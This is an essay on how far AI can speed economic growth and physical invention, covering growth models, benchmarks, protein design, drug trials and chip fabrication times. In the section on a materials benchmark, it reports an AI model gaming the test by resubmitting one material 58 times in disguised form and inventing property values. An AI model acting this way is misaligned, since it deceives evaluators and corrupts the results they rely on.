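Their choice of 0.3 for σ has better support. It comes from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Because those figures include the effect of firms automating more tasks, Jones and Tonetti argue that σ itself must be lower. They also note that the share of business income going to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent recently, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown.

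But these facts are about making goods and services, so they are little help in judging whether an engineer with unlimited computing could do without a wind tunnel. Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate elasticity for research, because ideas in it come from spending ordinary output.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise American output by less than 1 percent, because software is only about 2 percent of GDP. Half of all paid work accounts for about a third of GDP, and if AI did that work with infinite productivity, output would still rise by less than a fifth.

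Jones later published a similar calculation in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. A blog post by the journal's managing editor, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), reports that replacing half of all inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, but the gain would be 35 percent at 0.3 and 100 percent at 0.5. These are all one-off gains from automating a fixed set of tasks, so they don't show what happens if automation keeps spreading.

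### Slow and fast futures in the same model

Jones and Tonetti's model of the future lets automation spread. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find, so permanently doubling research spending would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only 26 percent. But each 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas improves machines by about 4 percent in one scenario and about 10 percent in the other.

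In the first scenario, AI continues the historical pattern for American business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with steady growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks.

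Economists use the term "singularity" for a date at which a model's equations give infinite output. Growth in the model accelerates so fast that the model must break down before that date, so the infinite output isn't a literal forecast.

Jones and Tonetti also try a version in which people must always do 3 percent of the tasks. Growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the historical scenario, though, this limit makes almost no difference for 75 years. During that time, no one could tell from growth figures whether the last tasks will ever be automated.

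The figures differ between versions. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) reported growth of up to 13 percent a year in the fast scenario, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere". *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a critical response, places that growth rate in 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2 in the version it discusses.

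What separates the two futures is mostly the rate at which automation spreads. Jones and Tonetti sum up the strength of the feedback in a number, Φ. With Φ above 1, growth explodes even if the population is constant, and below 1 it settles at a steady rate. Their approximation, using data from the start of the simulation, is

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h, the rate at which people improve at their tasks, is 0.5 percent a year, and g, the growth rate of total output, is 3 percent. The automation rate, x, is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Φ is about 1 (0.95 in the full calculation) when x is 1.7 percent, as in business generally, and about 2 when x is 4 percent, as in the computer industry. The elasticity is 0.3 in both cases, so an economy can be steady or explosive with the same degree of weak-link constraint.

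The term x/(1 − σ) also shows why. When machines take over a task, the people who did it can move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets more workers. If machines already did the automated tasks almost for free, output would grow by about 2.4 percent a year at an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year. At a rate of 50 percent, it would grow by about 71 percent a year, because the tasks that still needed people would limit output but would quickly become fewer.

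### Feedback between fields of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a far more dramatic result, with a singularity arriving within six years in its simulation. The model divides research into connected fields, so that progress or automation in one field makes research in others more productive. Davidson also co-wrote the Forethought estimate of how fast the number of robots could double.

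To see what the connections add, suppose the amount of research AI can do depends on the quality of its software multiplied by the number of its chips. Suppose also that 10 percent more research in either field eventually improves that field by a further 6 percent, because ideas get harder to find.

If only software research is automated, a 10 percent improvement in software leads to another 6 percent, then 3.6, then about 2.2, and the process dies out. If AI also does the chip research, the first 10 percent gives 6 percent better software and 6 percent more chip capacity. Together those mean about 12 percent more research, so the next round is bigger than the one before, and automating both fields can sustain an explosion that automating either one alone can't.

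Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop, and add an economic one in which higher output pays for more research. Either loop can help offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises the contrast between Davidson and colleagues and Jones and Tonetti as one about speed. In Davidson and colleagues' model, a singularity remains possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The pace of automation also determined whether growth exploded in the arithmetic of Φ. The two groups disagree more about how long each bottleneck will last than about what a bottleneck does.

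Jones and Tonetti use history as their guide. Firms have automated about 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year for seventy years, a period that included transistors, industrial robots and the internet. Even in the computer industry, the rate was only about 4 percent. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still decide which matrix to invert. The big gains come only after nearly all such bottlenecks are gone.

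Critics doubt that this history applies to a technology that can learn almost any task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised everything in the Jones and Tonetti model. It has a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks in fixed proportions. An improvement in AI therefore can't speed up AI research in particular, as it can with Davidson and colleagues' connected fields. Firms also can't concentrate their research on whichever task is the bottleneck, although that would be most profitable.

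Coey also suggests adding a third kind of worker to the model, digital labour, which grows with investment in AI instead of with the human population. This would loosen the model's main constraint, the slow growth of human labour. Coey acknowledges that proposing these extensions is much easier than building them.

Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because robots should match a typical human worker at general tasks by around 2030. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity σ stops mattering once weak links are no longer human labour. That is true of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti model, but an experiment can be slow even when no human labour is involved. If robots staffed every laboratory and an endurance test still took a year, the test would be a weak link and σ would matter as much as before. Bayesian Investor does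 expect other limits after 2030, with energy as the main example.

Growth in Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario is slow because people remain necessary for a long time, so the scenario isn't evidence that experiments will hold back AI. If AI and robots could do every task by 2030, the model would give little reason to expect slow growth afterwards.

### Do the models include the time that tests take?

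In Jones and Tonetti's equations, the flow of new ideas depends on this year's research spending and the current stock of ideas, and a new idea immediately makes machines more productive. The equations include no delay for test results. Doubling the capital that does a task also immediately doubles the task's output, which is a reasonable assumption for welding car doors but not for testing whether the doors will rust within ten years.

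The loops in Davidson and colleagues' model also carry gains between fields through research productivity and budgets, but neither loop represents waiting time. A related model, *GATE* (2025), comes somewhat closer by making it costly to expand investment too quickly, which slows the building of laboratories and chip factories. A firm can still build faster by paying more, but paying more can't make a year-long test finish in a month unless someone finds a different test.

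Jones and Tonetti arguably include testing implicitly, but only while growth stays near its past rate, because they set the productivity of research to match past growth, when researchers had to wait for their tests. In the delay equation, a ten-year wait at 2 percent growth leaves inventors with about 82 percent of all existing designs to build on. At 10 percent growth they have 37 percent, and at a growth rate of 1 a year they have less than a hundredth of 1 percent. A model fitted to seventy years of slow growth would reflect the loss at 2 percent but leave out most of the loss at the higher rates. The omission therefore hardly affects the historical scenario but overstates growth in the fast ones.

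Slow experiments most affect the prediction of a singularity, in which output becomes infinite by a finite date. Suppose that every feedback loop includes a wait of one year. During the first year, inventors can use only designs that already exist. There are finitely many of those, so inventors can add only a finite number of new ones by the end of the year. The same is true of every later year. Growth might still be extremely fast, but output could never become infinite on any date.

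A singularity can still happen only if at least one loop that can grow explosively on its own avoids the wait. Software research is the obvious candidate, because AIs can test much of it on existing computers. In the example with chips, though, software research died out without chip research. If new chips must be manufactured and tested before they can help with the next round, the combined loop has to wait for them. Under different assumptions, such as if each 10 percent of extra research improved software by a further 12 percent, software would grow explosively on its own. The physical economy would then have far better software, but new motors would still be delayed.

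The argument also assumes that the wait stays the same length, but inventors might use each round of progress to shorten the next round of tests. If the first round took ten years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the rounds would last 10, 5, 2.5 years and so on, and infinitely many would fit into twenty years. A minimum test time removes the singularity again. If the minimum were six months, inventors would reach it after about nineteen years and complete two rounds a year from then on. That pace would still be very quick by the standards of most industries, but reaching it would take much longer than "a year or two", because the first two rounds alone would take fifteen years.

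## What has AI invented so far, and how much of it has been made and tested?

In mathematics, there is almost no wait for test results. By July 2026, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that people can verify it extremely quickly, although a brute-force search was very unlikely to find it. Nobody had to build anything, and other mathematicians could use the result straight away.

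*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. By Cotra's measure, that is very roughly 70 years of progress per calendar year, not far below the 100 at the low end of fast-takeoff forecasts. Famous problems are only a small part of mathematics, so the figure for the whole field could be quite different.

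Software is nearly as easy to check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how the AI model Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. Even in software, much of the extra work doesn't lead to extra products. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

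A physical invention takes more steps, because someone has to compute a design, make it, show that it works and then produce it at scale.

### Five hundred materials and one recipe

The most direct recent test of AI on new materials is Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, which the San Francisco start-up released in August 2026. The company asked seven AI models to find an insulator for stacked computer chips. Putting memory directly on top of processors would save much of the energy that chips now spend on moving data, but the insulating layers in between trap heat. A successful material had to meet all of these criteria:

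- It conducts heat at more than 20 watts per metre-kelvin, over ten times as well as the silicon dioxide common in today's chips.
- Its dielectric constant is below 10, which limits interference between neighbouring wires.
- It is stiff enough to survive in a chip, with a Young's modulus of at least 20 gigapascals and a shear modulus of at least 6.
- It is dynamically stable, meaning that its atoms return to their places after a small nudge.

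The models searched entirely by computation. Each run used 30 to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The company checked the candidates with density functional theory, a standard way to calculate a material's properties from quantum mechanics. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, averaging 4.0 successful materials per run, and the weakest model averaged 1.3. Together, the seven models found over 500 previously unknown materials.

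Each model also had to write a recipe for making a thin film of its material, including the starting chemicals, the equipment and the reaction conditions. An AI grader marked the recipes using criteria written by thin-film experts, who had also reviewed its judgement. Of the recipes for more than 500 materials, the grader rated only one as plausible. More than nine in ten had flaws so serious that a reviewer wouldn't try them. The most common flaw was having no reasonable way to get the atoms into the intended arrangement.

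Finding a recipe for a material is harder than predicting that the material would be stable, because a stability calculation does not show which reactions would produce it. Suppose a chemist heats two powders to make a new compound. The powders may first form a different compound, which uses up the ingredients and does not react further. The intended compound then never forms, even if it would be perfectly stable.

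The one-in-500 figure measures success at writing recipes, though, so it is a poor estimate of how many of the materials chemists could make. Nobody tried the rejected recipes, and a skilled chemist might find better ones. When the company published its results, nobody had yet made the material that had a plausible recipe either. Discovered Materials was attempting it, but no outcome seems to be public yet.

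The models also padded their results. On an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times, each time describing it with a larger repeating block of atoms so that the software for spotting duplicates missed it. On another run it made 15 submissions in a row with an invented thermal conductivity. Discovered Materials recalculates thermal properties itself, so it can catch invented values quickly. In a laboratory, catching one might take a week and a new batch of samples.

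Discovered Materials has a commercial interest in the subject. Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes $9 million seed round* (2026) describes the company's aim as making materials discovery keep pace with AI's demand for computing. Because the company has its own laboratory, it has some reason to publicise that AI models can't do the laboratory work alone. However, it has released all of the computed materials for others to study.

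A bigger problem is that the seven models are no longer the newest. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of AI agents doing scientific research, compared with 24.7 percent for Fable 5 and 22.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. We don't yet know whether newer models also write better recipes for thin films, but it would be rash to treat a result from August as a lasting limit.

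Across materials science as a whole, computed candidates outnumber those that have been made by far more than 500 to one. *From prediction to realization*, an article on AI in materials discovery, reports that AI has identified millions of stable structures, of which chemists had made only several hundred by the time it was published. Most of the rest are untried rather than failed, because computers can propose crystals much faster than laboratories can make them.

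Researchers therefore filter candidates heavily before trying to make any of them. *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics* (Osama, 2026) describes a search for antiferromagnets, materials in which the magnetism of neighbouring atoms cancels out. The researchers' AI generated 110,000 structures. Computer filters left 80 candidates, of which 4 were stable according to further computer calculations.

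### The laboratory that runs at night

If computers propose more materials than people can make, one solution is to automate the lab work. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. The best-known one for materials is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. When it opened, Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* described a $2 million facility that had three robotic arms and eight furnaces and could handle up to 200 samples a day.

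The work goes round in a loop:

1. Software selects a compound that calculations predict to be stable, and proposes a recipe.
2. A robot measures and mixes the powders, and puts them in a furnace.
3. The robots scan the product with X-rays, which scatter at angles that depend on how the atoms are arranged.
4. Software compares the scattering pattern with the one expected for the target. If the product is wrong, it suggests another recipe.

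Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. The article doesn't explain how this was measured, but the figure is believable. In 2023 the lab did 21 experiments a day, so a researcher working at a hundredth of that speed would do about one every five days. At the lab's full 200 samples a day, the researcher would finish two a day.

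Much of that speed presumably comes from working all night and handling many samples at once. A powder that needs to bake for three hours still takes three hours, so the A-Lab increases the number of experiments by a larger factor than it cuts the wait for each one. But robots do remove the days a sample would sit on a shelf until somebody had time for it. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, says that people who must wait three months for an answer lose interest in the question, and that quick answers lead them to ask different questions.

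The robots still need people to fix faults. A jammed rack or spilled sample can stop all their work, and when that happens at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely.

People also had to correct the laboratory's first big result. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days. Chemistry World reported that outside critics examined the evidence and concluded that the lab hadn't discovered any new materials.

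Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later conceded part of this in *Author Correction*. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound because the software's training data had mistakenly included it. Then they re-examined the X-ray patterns for the other 40 by hand and confirmed 36. For the remaining four, they couldn't tell from X-rays alone whether the target compound was there.

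That leaves the A-Lab with a success rate of a little over 60 percent, which is still impressive for machines working alone without having seen the recipes. But it's weak evidence of invention, since making a known compound this way is closer to rediscovery. The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of targets. The A-Lab made powders, which are generally easier than thin films, and it could try again when a recipe failed. The models in Material Discovery Bench had to propose a good recipe without laboratory feedback.

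Other automated laboratories have improved processes that people already use. OpenAI connected one of its AI agents to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to work on producing proteins without living cells. The AI proposed a change, the robots tried it, and the result was used in the next attempt. Scientific American reports that over several rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the system brought the cost 40 percent below a published benchmark. All of this work was at laboratory scale.

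### Proteins are easy to make

A new protein is easier to make than a new crystal because most new proteins can be made by the same known method, while each new crystal needs its own recipe. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA specifies their order. A laboratory can buy DNA for almost any chain and add it to living cells or a cell extract, where the same molecular machinery builds the protein.

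Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, tested this route for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude had to design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. It received the targets, a computing budget and a 16,000-word guide to running such a project, and made the design decisions without human involvement. In sessions of 24 to 48 hours, it chose where on each target to bind, installed specialised design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs per target.

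Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. One of them returned results for 1,296 proteins, and about 95 percent (all but 61) formed in usable amounts without anyone devising a special method to make them. Far fewer bound to their targets, but the share was still high, at 354 of all 1,320 designs and 49 percent of the designs that Claude ranked first.

OpenAI tested whether a general-purpose model could design a protein's three-dimensional shape through reasoning and ordinary code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which designs to test. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports binding across five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the hit rates for this test and for two others in which GPT-6 models redesigned parts of existing antibodies.

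| Test | Designs tested | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2, new binders for five targets | 322 | 10.9% |
| GPT-6, redesigned nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 70% |
| GPT-6, redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 66% |
| Claude, new binders for 15 targets | 1,320 | 27% |
| Claude, new binders for the protein RBX1 | 90 | 31% |
| Entrants in an open competition, new binders for RBX1 | 245 | 4% |

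The table doesn't show that Claude designs proteins better than GPT-6.2, because the two models had different targets and Claude could use specialised programs for the shape as well as the sequence. The redesigned antibodies have high rates partly because the originals already bound.

The two rows for RBX1 are a fairer comparison because the target is the same. Claude's best design also bound about ten times more tightly than the competition's winner when a laboratory measured them side by side. Claude's reading material included reports from earlier design competitions, which may have given it an advantage.

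Binding is an early step in developing a medicine. A useful drug also has to reach the right tissue, change something there that matters to the patient, and do so without serious harm. A laboratory can measure binding in minutes, but the rest has to be tested in people.

### Rentosertib's long last step

The most advanced AI-designed medicine is probably rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI first to identify a protein called TNIK as a target and then to design a molecule that blocks it. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the results of a Phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug works. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more after 12 weeks, whereas the disease normally reduces the amount patients can breathe out. But 12 weeks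 is short for a disease that lasts years, and larger trials often fail to repeat good early results.

In July 2026, Insilico announced the start of Phase 3, the large trial that regulators usually require before approval, and it gave the first patient a dose in September. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. In the September announcement, the lead investigator expected approval in another three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030. Better molecular design can't bring that date forward much, because the molecule is finished and what remains is testing it in patients. The wait also affects anyone designing a rival TNIK drug, because Insilico's trials are the main evidence on whether TNIK is a good target.

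### What has reached the market?

Parts of computer chips are the strongest example of AI-designed products in mass production. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes an AI system that arranges the blocks of circuitry on Google's AI chips. Google has used its layouts in several generations of these chips, which run in its data centres. Nvidia has used AI to design individual circuits. Its H100 processor, which it sold in very large numbers, contains almost 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits*.

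*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* quotes Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who calls the AI's arithmetic circuits "bizarre" and says they are 20 to 30 percent better than human designs. One circuit for adding 64-bit numbers takes up 25 percent less area than the version from standard design software. Another Nvidia system needs one night on a single processor for a layout job that used to take eight engineers about ten months.

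These figures come from companies describing their own tools, and a smaller adder doesn't make the whole chip 25 percent better. Still, factories have made millions of copies of an AI design, and customers have bought them.

AI-designed chip layouts reached production quickly for the same reason that proteins are easy to make. A chip factory prints whatever pattern the designers send, so even an unusual adder needs no new manufacturing process. Engineers can also simulate a circuit accurately enough to find most mistakes before production. But the AI was improving one part of a known design. The new layouts would have been useless without the materials, the machines that print the patterns and the general plan of the chip, which all came from earlier work.

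The best-documented case in materials seems to be 7A77, an aluminium alloy. When a 3D printer melts ordinary high-strength aluminium powder, the metal tends to crack as it solidifies. HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, wanted to add tiny particles that would make the metal solidify in a finer pattern and resist cracking. Citrine, which makes software for materials research, says it searched 11.5 million combinations of powder and particles and gave HRL 100 to test.

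The alloy that came out of this is a real commercial product. Fabricating & Metalworking's *3D Printed High-Strength Aluminum* (2019) reports that HRL had put it on the market and that it was the first 3D-printing alloy to enter the Aluminum Association's register. In May 2023, nearly four years later, HRL Laboratories' *HRL’s 7A77 High-Strength Aluminum Alloy Added to List of Allowable Materials* (2023) announced that Formula One's rules now allowed the alloy in any part of a car. (Some other uses of a structural metal demand much more evidence.)

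Citrine's software was useful because it cut millions of options down to a number that people could test, but it didn't come up with the alloy or produce it by itself. HRL's scientists had already decided what kind of particle to look for, and the search combined machine learning with established physical rules about how metals solidify.

The example also predates today's language models, and no material they have proposed seems to have reached commercial production. That is only weak evidence against them so far. If a model had designed a perfect alloy in early 2025, and the alloy took as long to gain acceptance as 7A77 did, it wouldn't be in racing cars before about 2029. Finished products mostly reflect the AI of several years ago, unlike computed designs, which reflect this year's.

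### A productivity figure to ignore

For a few months, economists seemed to have measurements of the whole path from discovery to product. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a study of an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, the study credited the tool with 44 percent more new materials, 39 percent more patents and 17 percent more product innovations. The findings drew wide attention, including from *Nature*.

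MIT then investigated and said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists thanked in the paper, said the same and warned people not to rely on its findings.

The numbers fall at each stage from material to product, as someone who believes in bottlenecks would expect, and this may have made them easier to believe. People on either side of arguments about AI and growth may still cite them, but they should not count as evidence.

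Without that study, there is little good evidence on how much AI speeds up physical invention from beginning to end. Companies do report their own figures. Roche, for example, said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a candidate cancer drug 25 percent faster, according to Scientific American. That speedup is far less than a hundredfold but covers more of the process, although a candidate is still far from being an approved drug.

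### Will the early failure rates last?

If proteins are any guide, fast invention by AI probably doesn't erase the difference between catch-up and frontier growth. Shanehsazzadeh notes that the first AI protein-design projects screened between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find binders. Recent methods need only tens to hundreds, and about one in four of Claude's designs bound. General-purpose models are also catching up with specialised ones. 凤凰网 reports that 43.7 percent of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the structural requirements of the MotifBench benchmark, compared with 27.8 percent for the specialised program RFdiffusion. The OpenAI model's score comes from computation, and laboratory tests still have to confirm it.

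Something similar could happen with recipes for materials. MIT (2026) announced a model in February that suggests ways to make theoretical materials. In August, Berkeley Lab announced one that predicts which compounds will form as certain solids heat up, including temporary compounds and unwanted impurities. Unplanned reactions ruin many recipes. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI model predicts how certain solid materials form in minutes*, says the Berkeley model could eventually save laboratories some trial and error.

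Progress in materials science might be slower than it was for proteins, because the data are worse. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, credits the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, to a large and carefully curated collection of data. Materials scientists have much less data on how reactions unfold. They usually know what went into the furnace and what came out, but not what happened in between. The A-Lab is installing a furnace that will record the whole reaction, partly to build a similar collection.

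A high failure rate matters less when each test is quick and cheap. Discovered Materials says that a laboratory run takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. If a run cost $300 and only one attempt in 500 worked, finding a success would take about 500 runs and $150,000. A laboratory that could handle 200 samples a day would finish in two and a half days. Better recipes that raised the success rate to one in five would cut the cost to $1,500, but would shorten the search by only a couple of days.

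Late failures are much more expensive. If rentosertib doesn't work, Insilico may need years to find out, and running other trials in parallel wouldn't speed this up. AI could still help by predicting which drugs will fail before Phase 3 trials start, which would be worth far more than another improvement in binding. But it would need to predict what happens in patients over months or years, and there is far less training data on that than on whether one protein binds to another.

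## Which parts of prototyping and testing does faster thinking leave untouched?

Engineers rarely get a physical product right the first time. They design it, build a prototype, test it, and use what they learn to improve the design. One such round is a test cycle. The time it takes to develop a product is roughly

number of cycles × (thinking time + building time + testing time)

Cycles count separately here only when each needs results from the one before. Ten prototypes that engineers test side by side count as one cycle.

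Faster thinking can shorten every design cycle and make some cycles unnecessary. Suppose a new pump needs six cycles, each with four weeks of thinking, three weeks of building and five weeks of testing, for a total of 72 weeks. An AI that thinks instantly would cut this to 48 weeks. If its designs were so good that three cycles were enough, the pump would take 24 weeks. If robots could also build each prototype in one week, it would take 18.

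Testing takes 15 of the remaining 18 weeks. A test of whether a seal still holds after five weeks of pumping takes at least five weeks. Building can also involve waiting for concrete to harden, for large castings to cool slowly enough not to crack, or for living cells to grow. Better thinking can't speed up any of this directly. It might produce a concrete that hardens faster, or a test that reveals a leaky seal sooner, but somebody would then have to test those inventions too.

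### A new chip, month by month

AI can already do some chip design quickly. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word description of a processor into a layout ready for manufacturing in 12 hours. The processor was simple, about as fast as a low-power Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an improved agent that took 80 hours to design a more complicated chip for running AI models. Each agent produced only a design, and a factory would still have to make the chip.

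OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, has got much further. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run AI models in data centres. OpenAI (2026) says that the chip took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its own AI models sped up parts of the work. Tom's Hardware says designing a specialised chip from scratch usually takes one and a half to two years.

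It's hard to tell how much of the difference is due to AI. Broadcom also saves time by reusing logic from earlier chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The development time also depends on when the count starts. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts nine months from the first code describing the chip's logic, whereas Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024.

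The final design of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip went to the manufacturer in November 2025 (Peddie, *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, 2026), and by early 2026 the chip was running one of OpenAI's coding models. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems OpenAI compared it with. But production qualification was still under way, and OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centres at the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that large volumes will come only in 2027.

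That makes about 29 months from the first hiring to the first planned use, 13 of them after tape-out. Even if AI had designed the chip instantly, those 13 months would have remained. Engineers spent some of that time thinking, since they had to write software and interpret measurements, but much of it went to making and testing physical chips.

A chip factory takes months because it builds chips in layers and can't start one layer until the one below is done, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. The factory makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, shines a pattern onto it through a mask, etches the pattern and cleans the wafer. An advanced chip can need more than 80 masks, at one or two days each. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which EmbeddedRelated quotes, says a wafer takes about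 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Cutting up the wafer, packaging the chips and testing them can take another six weeks.

Most of that time is spent waiting, because the machines are so expensive that factories keep them busy and wafers have to queue. In a simple model with random arrivals, the total time a wafer spends at a machine is the processing time divided by the share of time that the machine is idle. A wafer therefore spends ten times its processing time at a machine that is busy 90 percent of the time, but only twice its processing time at one that is busy half the time. So an economy with plenty of spare factories could make prototypes much sooner. The best factories take about 0.8 days per mask, or about nine weeks for 80 masks. Going far below that would require removing the remaining queues or changing the process itself.

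Many chips then have to go through the factory again. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), most respondents who worked on custom chips needed several versions, and only 5 percent said their first was good enough for production, down from 14.4 percent in 2024.

The table shows how much time each kind of improvement would save for an advanced chip that needs three versions. It uses Jalapeño's nine months for the initial design and 26 weeks for each trip through the factory. The two months to measure each version and one month to plan each revision are assumptions.

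| Months spent on | Design and revision | Factory | Measurement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three versions, designed at today's speed | 11 | 18 | 6 | 35 |
| Three versions, designed instantly | 0 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| One version, designed instantly | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| One version, with short factory queues | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 |

Instant design saves 11 months, but getting the chip right the first time saves another 16. The biggest gain from better thinking would therefore come from needing fewer factory runs. The example exaggerates this a little, because some revisions change only the wiring in the upper layers, and a factory that has kept some wafers half finished can complete them with the new wiring. One manufacturer quoted by EmbeddedRelated finishes such wafers in as little as five weeks.

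AI has plenty of room to improve how often chips are right the first time. Errors in a chip's logic are still a major cause of revisions, and enough checking could catch them, because the design file describes the logic completely. According to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), checking already takes about half of project time. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants reported using AI for checking beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent described AI as broadly integrated.

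Still, first-time success fell while AI was spreading. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who presents the study, doesn't think the data establish a single cause. He suggests that chips have become complicated in a different way, with more processors, software and security requirements that affect one another. If companies use better tools to attempt harder chips, the number of cycles may stay high. The chips would then be better but wouldn't arrive any sooner.

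Extra cycles can delay a chip considerably. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Intel first powered on its Ice Lake server processor in December 2018, needed many revisions, and launched it in April 2021, 28 months later. Jalapeño's first version, by contrast, was good enough to run three large AI models. Its requirements were easier to meet in one respect, because a server processor has to run almost any program its buyers own.

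### Propellers and jet engines

An engineer can print a propeller for a small drone overnight and measure its thrust and noise in a few minutes. If thinking about the results takes another day, instant thinking doubles the pace, and a robot with several printers could get through dozens of designs a week. Some rocket parts can also be tested quickly. A small nozzle may take days to make, but a test firing lasts seconds or minutes, and a failure does little harm if nobody is nearby.

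A jet engine is at the other extreme. It has thousands of parts, and suppliers may need months to cast or forge some of them. American regulations then require, among other tests, a 150-hour endurance test. But an airline engine has to work for tens of thousands of hours, and some faults appear only in service. Airlines began flying Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan in 2016. In 2023 the company's owner disclosed that contaminated metal powder could cause some of the engine's discs to crack, and airlines had to remove more than a thousand engines for inspection.

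Faster thinking would therefore improve drones much sooner than airliners. This needn't stop an industrial explosion, because factories can keep building the old engine until the new one is ready. The delay would matter a great deal for some products, such as a cure for a disease, but very little for others, such as an engine that uses 10 percent less fuel.

### From a flask to a chemical plant

Chemical plants pose an extra difficulty because they differ so much from the flasks in which chemists first test a reaction. A reactor 2 metres across is 20 times as wide as a 10-centimetre flask of the same shape, so it holds 8,000 times as much liquid (20³) but has only 400 times as much wall area (20²). Each litre therefore has one-twentieth as much wall area through which to lose heat. If the reaction gives off heat, a mixture that stayed cool in the flask may spoil or even explode in the reactor.

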